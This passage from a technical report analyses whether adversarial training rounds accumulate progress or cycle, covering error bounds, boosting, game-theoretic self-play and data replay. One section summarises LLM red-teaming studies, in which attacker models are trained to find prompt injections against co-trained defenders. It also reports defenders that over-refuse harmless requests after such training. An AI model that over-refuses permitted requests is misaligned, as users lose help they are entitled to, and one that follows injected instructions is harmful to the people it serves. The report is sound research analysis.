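A learner that tolerates some error can repeat mistakes, but only a few at first. Suppose the starting distribution equals the target. The first model is wrong on at most ε of it. The second model trains on an equal mixture of two components. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error on either component is at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the third model is wrong on at most 3ε of any of its three components.

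These limits restrict how often two models are wrong together. The share of cases that both of the first two models get wrong is the first model's error rate times the second model's error rate on the first one's mistakes, or at most ε × 2ε. For the three pairs of models, the limits are

- models 1 and 2: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- models 1 and 3: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- models 2 and 3: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The vote is wrong only when at least one pair is wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². This bound is 2.75% for ε = 5% and 0.11% for ε = 1%. When ε is above about 9%, 11ε² is larger than ε, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over the first model.

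If the starting distribution differs from the target, the limit grows by 8ε times the distance between them. Shirali and colleagues define this distance by comparing how often two models of the learner's kind disagree on each distribution, and taking the largest difference that any pair can produce. With ε = 5%, a distance of 5% raises the limit from 2.75% to 4.75%, and a distance of 10% raises it to 6.75%, which exceeds ε. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the ordinary data already resemble the target, but teams often use adversarial selection because they suspect that their data don't resemble it.

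These results apply to a vote among the models from different rounds. For the third model alone, the same reasoning allows an error of up to 3ε on the starting distribution, or 15% when ε is 5%, and the limit gets looser with every round. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee improvement for a team that deploys only its newest model.

### Why more rounds may not help

An old weakness can return even while all the old data stay in the mixture. Suppose a model trains on the starting data and 19 batches of errors, all weighted equally, so that each of the 20 components makes up 5% of the mixture. If the learner's tolerance is 5%, the model may get one whole batch wrong, provided it makes no other mistakes. If that batch is the sarcastic restaurant reviews from an early round, the sarcasm weakness returns in full. This can happen because the tolerance applies to the mixture as a whole, and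 every new batch reduces the weight of each old one.

Shirali and colleagues use this weakness to prove that, in the worst case, the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run. For ε = 5%, that is about 0.03%. With that tolerance, the smallest version of their construction has 3,200 equally common cases, which could be reviews. Each of the first 40 models gets 40 of them wrong: one that every model misses and 39 that no other model misses. Every earlier batch contains 40 reviews, and a new model misses only the shared one, so its error on each batch is 2.5%, which is within the tolerance. Voting corrects the mistakes that only one model makes, which leaves the shared mistake and keeps the vote's error at 1 in 3,200.

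The 41st model can be an exact copy of the first, with the same 40 mistakes. It gets the whole first batch wrong, along with 2.5% of each of the other 39 batches and, if the starting data match the target, 1.25% of those data. Its average error over the 41 components is 4.85%, which is still within the tolerance. In a cross-round table, the score on the first batch would drop from 97.5% to zero. The later models can keep repeating the earlier ones forever. Shirali and colleagues call the cause a form of catastrophic forgetting, but this report calls it cyclical progress because it can happen without training on new data damaging an existing model.

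Giving some batches more weight than others does not remove the error floor. The proof holds for any weights, because the shared mistake makes up the same small part of every batch. Giving some models more votes doesn't remove the floor either, since they all get the same review wrong. The floor therefore applies even when the newest model gets all the votes, though in the example that model's error is 1.25%, 40 times the floor.

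The construction requires a kind of model flexible enough to label 8/ε² cases in every possible way, but Shirali and colleagues also prove a similar lower bound for much simpler models. They choose both the target distribution and the models' mistakes to make the outcome as bad as possible. If the models erred independently, the error of a vote would approach zero as more models joined it.

They conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. This is true of how the error scales with ε, since both limits are proportional to ε², but the constants differ widely. For ε = 5%, three rounds guarantee an error of at most 2.75%, while the floor is 0.03%, so further rounds could reduce the error 88-fold without contradicting either theorem.

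### Label noise

The floor assumes that every label is correct. Suppose instead that a share δ of the target cases have labels that are effectively coin flips, for instance because annotators guess when a review is too ambiguous to judge. Any model gets half of these wrong on average, and annotators looking for errors will keep finding them.

With δ = 10% and ε = 1%, the first model gets wrong noisy cases that make up 5% of the target and clean cases that make up at most 1%. At least five-sixths of the first batch is therefore noise. Mixing that batch in equal parts with the starting data raises the noisy share of the training data from 10% to about 47%.

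Later batches can contain less noise, because the weight of the starting data shrinks and the learner may make more mistakes on clean cases. The noisy share can be as low as a third in the tenth batch, but the noisy share of the whole mixture stays above 46% through all ten batches. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when δ is larger than ε, noisy cases make up at least a constant share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. They warn that models trained on such data may do worse than expected on the clean cases.

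This is a strong reason to check labels before retraining. Wallace and colleagues kept a hypothesis only if all three checkers agreed on its label, or if four out of five did after a disagreement. This rule and a spam filter together removed 30% of the hypotheses that workers wrote without a model, 35% of those they wrote against the static model and 37% of those they wrote against the dynamic one. The difference is in the direction the theorem predicts but smaller than it might suggest, partly because these collections include many attempts that failed to fool the model. However, strict filtering also removes valid examples that people find difficult.

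### Nested rounds

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a design with a lower floor. In their nested design, a team first runs three rounds and takes the majority vote of the three models. Annotators then look for examples that this vote, rather than a single model, gets wrong. The team adds those examples to the starting data, runs three more rounds, and repeats the process once. The final classifier is a majority vote among the three votes, built from nine models.

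The error of this classifier is of order ε³ when the starting distribution is close enough to the target. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is at least ε³/2, so the second level of voting does not reduce the error from ε² to ε⁴, even though the first level reduced it from ε to ε². The table compares the limits for the two designs, using the constants from the proofs and a starting distribution equal to the target.

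| Tolerance ε | Vote after 3 rounds, at most | Floor for any number of ordinary rounds | Nested vote, at most | Floor for the nested vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 0.03% | 6.8% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

The nested design has the better guarantee only when the tolerance ε is below about 2%, and it provably beats the ordinary design's floor only when ε is below about 0.02%. The theorem's constants are probably loose, so the nested design may well do better than this in practice, but for a learner with a 5% tolerance the theorem doesn't help much in choosing between the two.

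The nine rounds must also run in sequence, because teams of annotators working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. A third level of nesting would take 27 rounds, more than any empirical project that Shirali and colleagues knew of. Attacking a combination of models is easier to adopt on its own. Kiela and colleagues recommend it for a different reason, which is to make the data depend less on one target model. Dynabench began its fourth round of natural language inference against two models with different architectures.

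### The link to boosting

Boosting is an older technique that builds an accurate vote out of many less accurate models. It trains each new model on data that give more weight to the cases that the current vote gets wrong or only narrowly right. Shirali and colleagues show that if annotators could supply data in this form, the vote's error would have no floor. After t updates of AdaBoost, a standard boosting algorithm, the error is at most

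exp(−(1 − 2ε)² t / 2)

For ε = 5%, this drops below the 0.03% floor after 20 updates.

Boosting avoids this stall. In the ordinary rounds of the example with 3,200 reviews, the review that every model misses never makes up more than a fortieth of the mixture, so the learner can miss it indefinitely. Boosting multiplies that review's weight each time a model misses it, until the weight exceeds the tolerance and the learner has to get the review right.

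Shirali and colleagues consider the method impractical here because calculating the weights requires a sum over all possible cases, and because the team would have to sample from the target distribution, which may not be possible. They also analyse a version that only asks annotators for cases that the vote gets wrong or narrowly right. This version converges too, but its error bound is proportional to the number of possible inputs, which makes the bound useless for text. A team can still apply the basic idea to examples it has already collected, by counting how many saved models get each example wrong and giving extra weight to the examples that nearly all the models get wrong.

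Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a way to repair a model repeatedly without retraining it. Outsiders must submit both a rule that identifies a group of inputs and a model that does better on that group. If the improvement holds up on held-out data, the organisers add the pair to the existing system. For example, someone might submit a detector for sarcastic reviews and a better classifier for them. If sarcastic reviews are 2% of the total and the error rate on them falls from 60% to 30%, the overall error rate falls by 0.6 percentage points.

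Reviews outside the group keep their old predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that later fixes for overlapping groups never raise the error on a repaired group by much. They also prove that the process ends with either the best possible model or one that no participant can improve.

This is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' theory because participants in a bias bounty must supply a model that fixes each failure they find, while annotators in ordinary rounds only have to find failures. The bounty design still shows that progress need not be cyclical when people keep searching for failures, because it stores each repair separately and no learner has to fit all of them within one tolerance. However, it can't repair a weakness on inputs missing from the organisers' data. The organisers would have no examples on which to check the fix, whereas adversarial annotators can write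 such examples.

### Simulated rounds

A worst case may be very rare, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs sampled from SNLI, a standard inference dataset. For each dataset, they trained a small network and kept only the examples it classified correctly, which guaranteed that a network of the same design could get every remaining example right. In each round, they trained a new network on all these examples, with extra weight on those that earlier networks had got wrong. The runs differed only in the networks' random starting weights and other chance effects of training.

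In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of a vote over all the networks trained so far stayed above zero on both datasets. No example left the training data, and no step in the procedure was designed to cause forgetting.

Shirali and colleagues then tested whether bad runs resembled their worst case. They measured how often the vote also made a mistake that two networks in the run shared. In the worst case this happens every time, at least until the models begin to repeat. On CIFAR-10, this measure at round 4 had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25, compared with only 0.18 for the vote's error at round 4. On SNLI, the measure at round 6 had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. This suggests that shared mistakes hold back real networks, although on CIFAR-10 they account for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

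The spread between runs was about the same in every round. Shirali and colleagues infer from this that good and bad runs stay that way, but the spread could also stay constant while the runs kept changing rank. The weak correlation between early and final error on CIFAR-10 is evidence against their inference.

They also claim that the error reaches a lower bound no matter how long the rounds continue, but 25 rounds cannot show this. The networks were also tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable weights, and the simulations measured their errors on the same examples they trained on. A network large enough to fit all those examples would act like the perfect learner, and a vote of three would make no errors on them. The simulations are therefore evidence about learners that struggle to fit their training data. Large modern models often fit theirs easily, and their errors on new cases depend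 on factors the simulations leave out.

### Will annotators fix every bias in the limit?

For a perfect learner, the theory supports a version of Kiela and colleagues' claim that annotators will fix any bias in the limit. Only a limited number of models can have an error rate above any given level, so almost all later models have low error rates.

For an imperfect learner, the claim is not guaranteed to hold. In the example with 3,200 reviews, the annotators do everything Kiela and colleagues hope for. In every round, they find the review that the learner always misses, label it correctly and add it to the training data. The bias persists because the learner can miss that review and still meet its target. Adding annotators or rounds would not change this, but reducing the learner's tolerance, ε, would. Reducing it from 5% to 1% lowers the floor by a factor of 25.

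Testing on all rounds would still reveal the 41st model's failure on the first batch, and the theorem does not cover a team that then rejects the model. The theorem also proves only that a bad sequence exists, so annotators might still fix most biases in most projects. That claim is weaker than the one Kiela and colleagues make, and only measurements can settle it.

### Gains over 20 rounds

The 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues is compatible with the theory, even though the dynamic data kept improving accuracy long after the third round. The theorem describes the worst case, so any particular sequence of rounds can still go well, and the study covered only one sequence. Wallace and colleagues also scored a single model, while the theorem applies to a vote over the models from all rounds.

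The theory and the experiment also differ in the amount of data. Each batch in the theory contains the complete distribution of a model's errors, while each batch in the experiment contained about 350 verified hypotheses, so after three rounds the model had been trained on only around 1,000. Much of the later improvement could simply come from the larger sample, an effect the theory leaves out because its samples are effectively infinite from the start.

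Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because performance on their validation data was beginning to level off. Shirali and colleagues say their theory provides a causal explanation for the bottlenecks seen in experiments, but its error floor is much too low to explain this plateau. The final model got 15.6% of the test hypotheses wrong, while the floor is under 0.3% even for a learner with a tolerance of 15%. Spreading a fixed tolerance over more and more batches might still cause losses larger than the floor, but only separate scores on the old batches could show this.

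Some of the shortfall was due to RoBERTa, which did not learn everything useful in the data. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on the dynamic data from all 20 rounds, it reached 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for RoBERTa. The choice of data also mattered less for ALBERT. It reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, so its advantage from dynamic data was 2.7 points, about half of RoBERTa's.

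## Cycles when the opponent also learns

In Shirali and colleagues' theory, a case that the model must get right in the first round must still be right in the twentieth. But when the attacker is another model that trains at the same time, each side's best move depends on what the other is currently doing. Progress can then be cyclical even if neither side forgets anything.

### Two games that go round

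Suppose a team builds a program for rock-paper-scissors and in each round trains a new version to beat the last one. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Every version wins all its games against its predecessor, yet version 301 plays the same way as version 1. This would happen even if the team kept copies of all the earlier versions, because training uses only the latest one.

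Small gradient steps can produce a cycle too. In the game f(x, y) = xy, one player chooses x and wants the product to be low, while the other chooses y and wants it to be high. At the equilibrium, (0, 0), neither player can gain by changing their own number. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, the new values are

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

Squaring both and adding them cancels the mixed terms, which leaves

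x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium once in about 63 steps and end up about 37% further away. With η = 0.01, they take about 628 steps to circle it and end up 3% further away. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never bring the players closer. If they take turns instead, each responding to the other's latest number, the distance stays within fixed limits but does not shrink to zero.

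Neither player has old data to forget, but each player's task changes whenever the other player moves. In the earlier model with two weights, the two tasks stayed the same, so repeated training on them approached a joint solution.

### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Most games allow both real progress and cycling. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the two. In the paper, φ(v, w) is the margin by which agent v beats agent w, such as v's win rate minus 50%. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w).

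A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the margin is the difference between ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. A game is cyclic if every agent's average margin over all possible opponents is zero, so that losses to some opponents offset any wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

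The invented table below gives win rates, in per cent, for three versions of a program.

| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Version 2 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Version 3 | 60 | 70 | 50 |

Each new version beats its predecessor in 70% of games, 20 points above 50%. If the game were purely transitive, these margins would add up and version 3 would beat version 1 in 90% of games (about 84% on the Elo scale used in chess), but it wins only 60%. Averaging each row gives ratings of −10, 0 and +10 points relative to 50%. The transitive part therefore explains 10 points of each version's margin over its predecessor, and the other 10 points are cyclic.

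The disc game is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point inside a circle, and agent v's margin over agent w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent that takes gradient steps against a copy of itself, with learning rate η, circles the centre, and each step multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²) until it reaches the edge. Each new version beats the previous one, but the agent's average margin over all agents remains zero.

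*A-PSRO* (2023) says that real games typically have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and reports that learners that follow the gradient often stagnate in the cyclic part. The size of the cyclic part depends on the model as well as the opponents. For instance, the restaurant classifier's cycle between sarcasm and sincere raves disappears once the classifier can also detect complaints. Learning to read the word "not" correctly would probably help against almost any annotator, so it belongs to the transitive part.

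Attackers and defenders do not fit this framework directly, because an attacker never plays another attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fakes, because they are asymmetric in the same way. One way to restore the symmetry is to treat the attacker and defender from the same round as a single player. The margin of round i over round j is then the success rate of attacker i against defender j minus the success rate of attacker j against defender i. This margin gives ratings for whole rounds in the same way as in the table.

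### A cycle in the game or a fault in the training

A team can check whether training is going in circles by playing saved checkpoints from all rounds against one another. If the newest version beats almost every old one, the gains are accumulating. If version 3 beats version 2, version 2 beats version 1, and version 1 beats version 3, the gains are at least partly cyclic.

Version 3 may lose to version 1 because no strategy beats both opponents, or because training against version 2 overwrote a skill that could have coexisted with the new one. As with ordinary data, joint training helps to tell these causes apart. The team can freeze the saved opponents and train a single model against all of them at once. If that model loses to none of them, the game did not force the cycle. If it fails, either the game has a built-in cycle or the model is too small. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed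 move loses to one of the three opponents, and the best joint training can find is a random mix that breaks even.

Saved checkpoints also contain only the strategies that training has found so far. A team that had saved only rock and paper would see steady progress, because paper beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a seemingly inferior agent may be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has discovered yet.

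*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that trained no weights, so forgetting in the weights could not cause a cycle. A fixed language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited short programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the system searched for a new program that could beat earlier winners, and it kept every winner unchanged.

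The researchers varied how many past winners a new program had to face, and counted cycles of three programs in which each beat the next. Across 96 runs, the total number of cycles was 77% lower when each new program faced up to ten past winners than when it faced only the latest. Even in the runs with a single opponent, each round's search started from all the earlier winners, so the old solutions were available, but nothing in the search rewarded keeping what made them successful against older opponents.

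Progress and cycling occurred together in these runs. At every history length, later programs on average beat or tied a larger share of human-written programs they had never faced. Training against a single fixed opponent produced much narrower skill. When Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs, the specialists collectively beat or tied 96.3% of those programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

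### Training against past opponents

The simplest remedy is to keep training against old opponents. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame (1997), devised for evolving populations of game players, stores the best individual from every generation. New players compete against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents, which takes extra storage and more games. The method doesn't guarantee convergence, and a small sample can miss the one old champion that exposes a returning weakness. *Digital Red Queen* in its full form is close to a hall of fame in which every new program meets all the past champions. Its number of cycles fell, which is evidence for the approach, but each past opponent has less influence on training as the history grows. The same dilution allowed errors to return in Shirali and colleagues' theory.

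Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains each new version against the average of all past play, so it needs either every past version or a running count of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock and switches moves whenever two are equally good plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. After these 12 rounds, the record contains four rocks, five papers and three scissors. The best reply to a move drawn at random from this record gains a net 1/12 of a win per game, compared with 1/300 after 300 rounds.

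Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this average approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. The theorem doesn't cover the newest version, which still plays a single move that an opponent can beat every time. A team that ships only its latest model would get the same cycling, though with longer stretches between changes. To benefit from the theorem, the team would have to pick a saved version at random for each game, or train one model to imitate the mix of saved versions.

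*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that chooses the mixture of opponents more carefully. PSRO stores a population of players and a table of results between them. In each round, it computes a mixture from the table, often the equilibrium of the game restricted to the stored players. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture and adds the new player to the population.

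Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock alone. The first new player plays paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next player plays scissors. With all three moves in the population, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, and no reply can beat that, so the search ends. If each round finds an exact best reply, this version of the method reaches an equilibrium in any game with finitely many strategies, though it may have to add many of them first. Neural networks find only approximate replies. Lanctot and colleagues also found that in coordination games, players that learned independently adapted too closely to their training partners, and that PSRO reduced this problem significantly.

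Training takes the most compute, because each round requires training a new player that is good against the whole mixture. The table also grows with the square of the number of stored players. Twenty players form 190 pairs, and each pair may need many games for a reliable result.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared several of these methods on two games in which players divide limited resources between locations. With the same number of training steps, ordinary self-play did worst. Training against an equal mixture of all past players, a form of fictitious play, did about as well as training against the equilibrium mixture. Part of the advantage over self-play came from having old players available at the end. When they kept every version that self-play had produced and evaluated them as a population, self-play came closer to the other methods in one game and did slightly better than training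 against either mixture in the other. Their comparison did not count the computation needed to fill in the tables.

The best method in these experiments trained each useful player against the opponents it already beat or tied with, ignoring the ones it lost to. This is the opposite of adversarial rounds, which train a model on its weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a varied population, but training players on their weaknesses made them more alike, and in the disc game it pulled them towards the centre. The agent at the centre, though, ties with every opponent, which is the best any single agent in that game can do. Training on weaknesses may therefore suit a team that needs one dependable defender better than a team that needs a variety of attackers.

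AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind described in 2019, combined several of these ideas in a league. The league stored frozen copies of its players as they trained. Its main agents played about 35% of their games against current versions of themselves and 50% against past players, with more games against the ones that were harder to beat. The remaining 15% were mainly against old opponents that an agent could no longer beat, to retrain forgotten skills. Separate players called exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

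The league produced an agent ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but there is no proof that the league's training converges. It trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and stored almost 900 players. That is far beyond most teams' budgets, but they can easily reserve some training for opponents the model used to beat. Storing an attacker also has an advantage over storing examples of attacks, because the attacker can write new ones for the current model.

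### Language models that attack and defend

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack other models and then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider places in a web page, file or message to take over a model's behaviour. The attacker earned a reward for valid, successful attacks, while the defenders, which trained at the same time, earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, and the results most relevant to cycling come from smaller controlled or preliminary experiments.

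In one of these experiments, the attacker's success rate against the current defender repeatedly rose as the attacker found new strategies and fell as the defender learned to resist them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI interpret this as healthy learning, but a cyclic game like rock-paper-scissors would produce the same kind of curve. Their comparison of saved checkpoints is better evidence. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender on a task that tested whether models put a developer's instructions before a user's. In a purely cyclic game, each gain against one defender would have come with a loss against another, so much of the attackers' improvement on this task was transitive.

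The claim covers only attackers. The corresponding test for defenders would be whether the latest one resists attackers from every earlier round. OpenAI did measure the defenders on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. Their average robustness rose roughly steadily during training, and it rose faster and finished higher than when the attackers were fixed models without special training. This makes a complete cycle unlikely, although an average over several tests could still hide the loss of one defence.

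The choice of opponents also mattered for the attackers. In preliminary runs, attackers trained with a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training an attacker against a fixed defender made it better against that defender but worse against others. Including many defenders with different strengths led to more varied attacks. OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

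The final GPT-Red trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Its success rate in one held-out exercise fell steadily across the releases after GPT-5.3, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Since GPT-Red had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, this result partly measures defence against a familiar opponent. But GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for a public competition, apart from one that the automatic grader had scored wrongly.

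A narrow attacker stops testing the defender's old defences, which can then weaken unnoticed. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) similarly warns that game-playing methods which fail to find varied strategies get trapped in local cycles that other players can easily exploit.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing in three runs, each with 24 updates to a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 12 to a smaller defender. Diversity was the average distance between vector representations of attacks with the same goal. By the end, the attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity. Their success rate rose over the same period, so a team that tracked only that rate would have seen steady improvement. In two of the runs, diversity first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its initial level, so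 a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

Defenders that adapt do not seem to be the main cause of the loss of attacker diversity. A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared an attacker facing a frozen defender with one facing a defender that kept learning. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker facing the frozen defender retained 50% of its diversity, while the other retained 89%. Each condition was run only once, but the three earlier attackers, which all faced learning defenders, still retained more than 50% after 24 updates. Tava's most likely explanation is that the reward counted only success. Successful attacks resembled each other more than the full set did, so rewarding them made later attacks more alike. A learning defender delayed this but did not prevent it.

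In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse in a similar system at Microsoft. Two techniques that preserve randomness in word choice did little to restore the variety of strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or training against a more diverse pool of defenders.

### What co-trained defenders lose

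A defender can also become safer but less useful to ordinary users, for example by refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three methods that train an attacker and a defender together, with every defender starting as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, along with two measures of ordinary usefulness. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper.

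| Defender | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered | ARC-C science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 95.6 | 90.3 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

Self-RedTeam lost almost ten points on science questions and nearly 13 on harmless requests, and became only slightly safer. It uses the same weights for attacker and defender, so the two roles might have interfered with each other, but the comparison does not isolate that factor. AdvGame kept its score on science questions but lost 14 points on harmless requests, so its main problem on these tests was over-refusal rather than lost knowledge.

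Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders largely avoided both losses. Every training batch included harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them, so a defender that refused everything would have scored badly. On another set of harmless requests, from WildJailbreak, the share that the model answered still fell from 99.2% to 95.6% after training against the smaller attacker. It fell to 88.8% after training against the larger attacker, which produced the safer defender.

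Tava also checked for over-refusal and found increases of 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points. These are net increases of two, zero and one refusals, because the test had only 56 harmless prompts, which is far too few to detect a small loss. Both studies compare defenders with their starting point, so they can reveal damage to ordinary abilities but not whether a defence learned in an early round disappeared in a later one.

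Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested defences against attacks from different rounds. One language-model agent searched for requests that got past a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful conversations, and another wrote new rules to stop them. Over four rounds, the share of current attacks that the guardrail blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns in a successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. Newer guardrails did better than older ones on attacks from all four rounds, including the first.

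No model weights changed in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Both agents started afresh in every round, and only the guardrail's growing set of rules carried over. The researchers conclude that the system avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting in neural networks, because new rules could not overwrite old ones the way training overwrites weights. The gains from separate rounds did accumulate, which is evidence against cyclical progress in this system.

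Storing each fix outside the model, like the separate repairs in a bias bounty, protects the fix from later training. But a growing list of rules may block more and more legitimate requests. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of false alarms stayed low over four rounds, which are too few to show how a much longer list would behave.

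## Replaying earlier data

Unlike the rules of a guardrail, most fixes from adversarial rounds exist only in the model's weights, which the next round changes. Replay protects these fixes by mixing earlier data, or substitutes for it, into later training. The model then minimises

L = (1−ρ) L_new + ρ L_old

where L_new is the average loss on the newest batch, L_old is the average loss on earlier examples, and ρ is the replay fraction. A team can do this by drawing each training example from the old data with probability ρ and from the new batch otherwise.

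If one set of weights fits both old and new data, ρ mainly affects how long training takes to find it. Suppose the model in the two-weight example has learned task 1 and now trains on task 2 while replaying task 1. The mixed loss is zero only at the joint solution, (1, 1), whether ρ is 1% or 50%. But after 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the error on task 1 is 0.48 without replay, 0.33 with 1% replay and 0.02 with 10%. A team that replays very little and stops early may therefore see hardly any benefit.

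If the old and new labels conflict, ρ determines the compromise between them. In the single-weight example, where the old target is 1 and the new target is −1, training settles at w = 2ρ − 1. With 10% replay (ρ = 0.1), w is −0.8, so the model is off by 1.8 on the old example and by 0.2 on the new one.

### Choosing what to keep

Suppose a project starts with 100,000 ordinary reviews, collects 1,000 adversarial ones in each of 20 rounds, and has room to store 2,000 examples. A random sample of all the reviews would contain about 1,667 ordinary reviews and 17 from each round.

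Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of the data seen so far, even if nobody knows in advance how much data will arrive. The first k examples fill the k places in the store. After that, example number i enters with probability k/i and replaces a stored example picked at random. Each stored example survives this step with probability 1 − 1/i, so every example seen so far has the same chance, k/i, of being in the store.

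Giving every example an equal chance of being kept works well for a steady stream of similar data, but here it leaves very few old failures. If one weakness makes up 5% of a round's batch, a sample of 17 from that batch has a 42% chance of missing it. A fixed quota for each round reduces this risk. With 1,000 places for ordinary reviews and 50 for each round, the chance of missing the weakness falls to 8%. The quotas can be larger in early rounds, and the team can randomly remove examples from them as the number of rounds grows.

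Another rule is to keep the examples on which the current model has the highest loss. This concentrates replay on the model's weak points, but it also repeats adversarial selection inside the store. Plain reviews drop out of the store, so replay can't stop the model from getting worse at them, and mislabelled examples accumulate.

Over adversarial rounds, the store has to keep both old failures and ordinary cases, so fixed quotas filled at random are probably the best choice. The team could reserve a few places for hard examples with rechecked labels. It also has to keep the test sets for the cross-round table out of the store. This advice is based on the sampling arithmetic, because the replay experiments described below used ordinary tasks and texts rather than examples chosen to fool the current model.

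### The cost of 20 rounds

The table counts how many examples a model processes if every round brings n new ones and training passes over its data once.

| Training data in each round | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 20n | 100n |
| New examples with 10% replay | about 22n | about 111n |
| New examples and a stored fifth of all earlier ones | 58n | 1,090n |
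| Everything collected so far | 210n | 5,050n |

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) notes that a replay fraction of ρ requires 1/(1−ρ) times as many training steps, and the second row uses this formula. Cumulative training takes n units of compute in the first round and 20n in the twentieth, for a total of 210n. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, as does the total compute needed to go through a store that keeps a fixed share of every batch.

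These totals leave out the data a project starts with, which can add more training than the data collected in the rounds. Dynabench's hate-speech project began with 470,000 statements, about 46 times as many as it collected in an average round. Training on them again in each of 20 such rounds would raise the total for cumulative training from 210n to more than 1,100n. For a small classifier, even this much training may cost less than the annotators' wages, in which case there is little reason to reduce it.

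Replay requires little extra training partly because it gives each old round very little weight. In the example with 1,000 new reviews per round, 10% replay adds only about 111 old ones. By the last round, with the quotas above, fewer than three of them come from any one earlier round. The same dilution lets errors return in Shirali and colleagues' theory, so a team may have to raise ρ as the rounds go on.

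Storage is rarely the main expense. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cloud machine with eight A100 GPUs can cost over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month. A team that is allowed to keep its data can store all of it and replay only a sample, which also lets the team change the quotas later.

### Dataset aggregation

Cumulative training has a well-known guarantee in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program trained only on an expert's laps of a racing game has never seen the track from its edge, so a small mistake that takes it there may lead to more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a program with an error rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many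 as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own.

Their solution, dataset aggregation (DAgger), resembles adversarial rounds:

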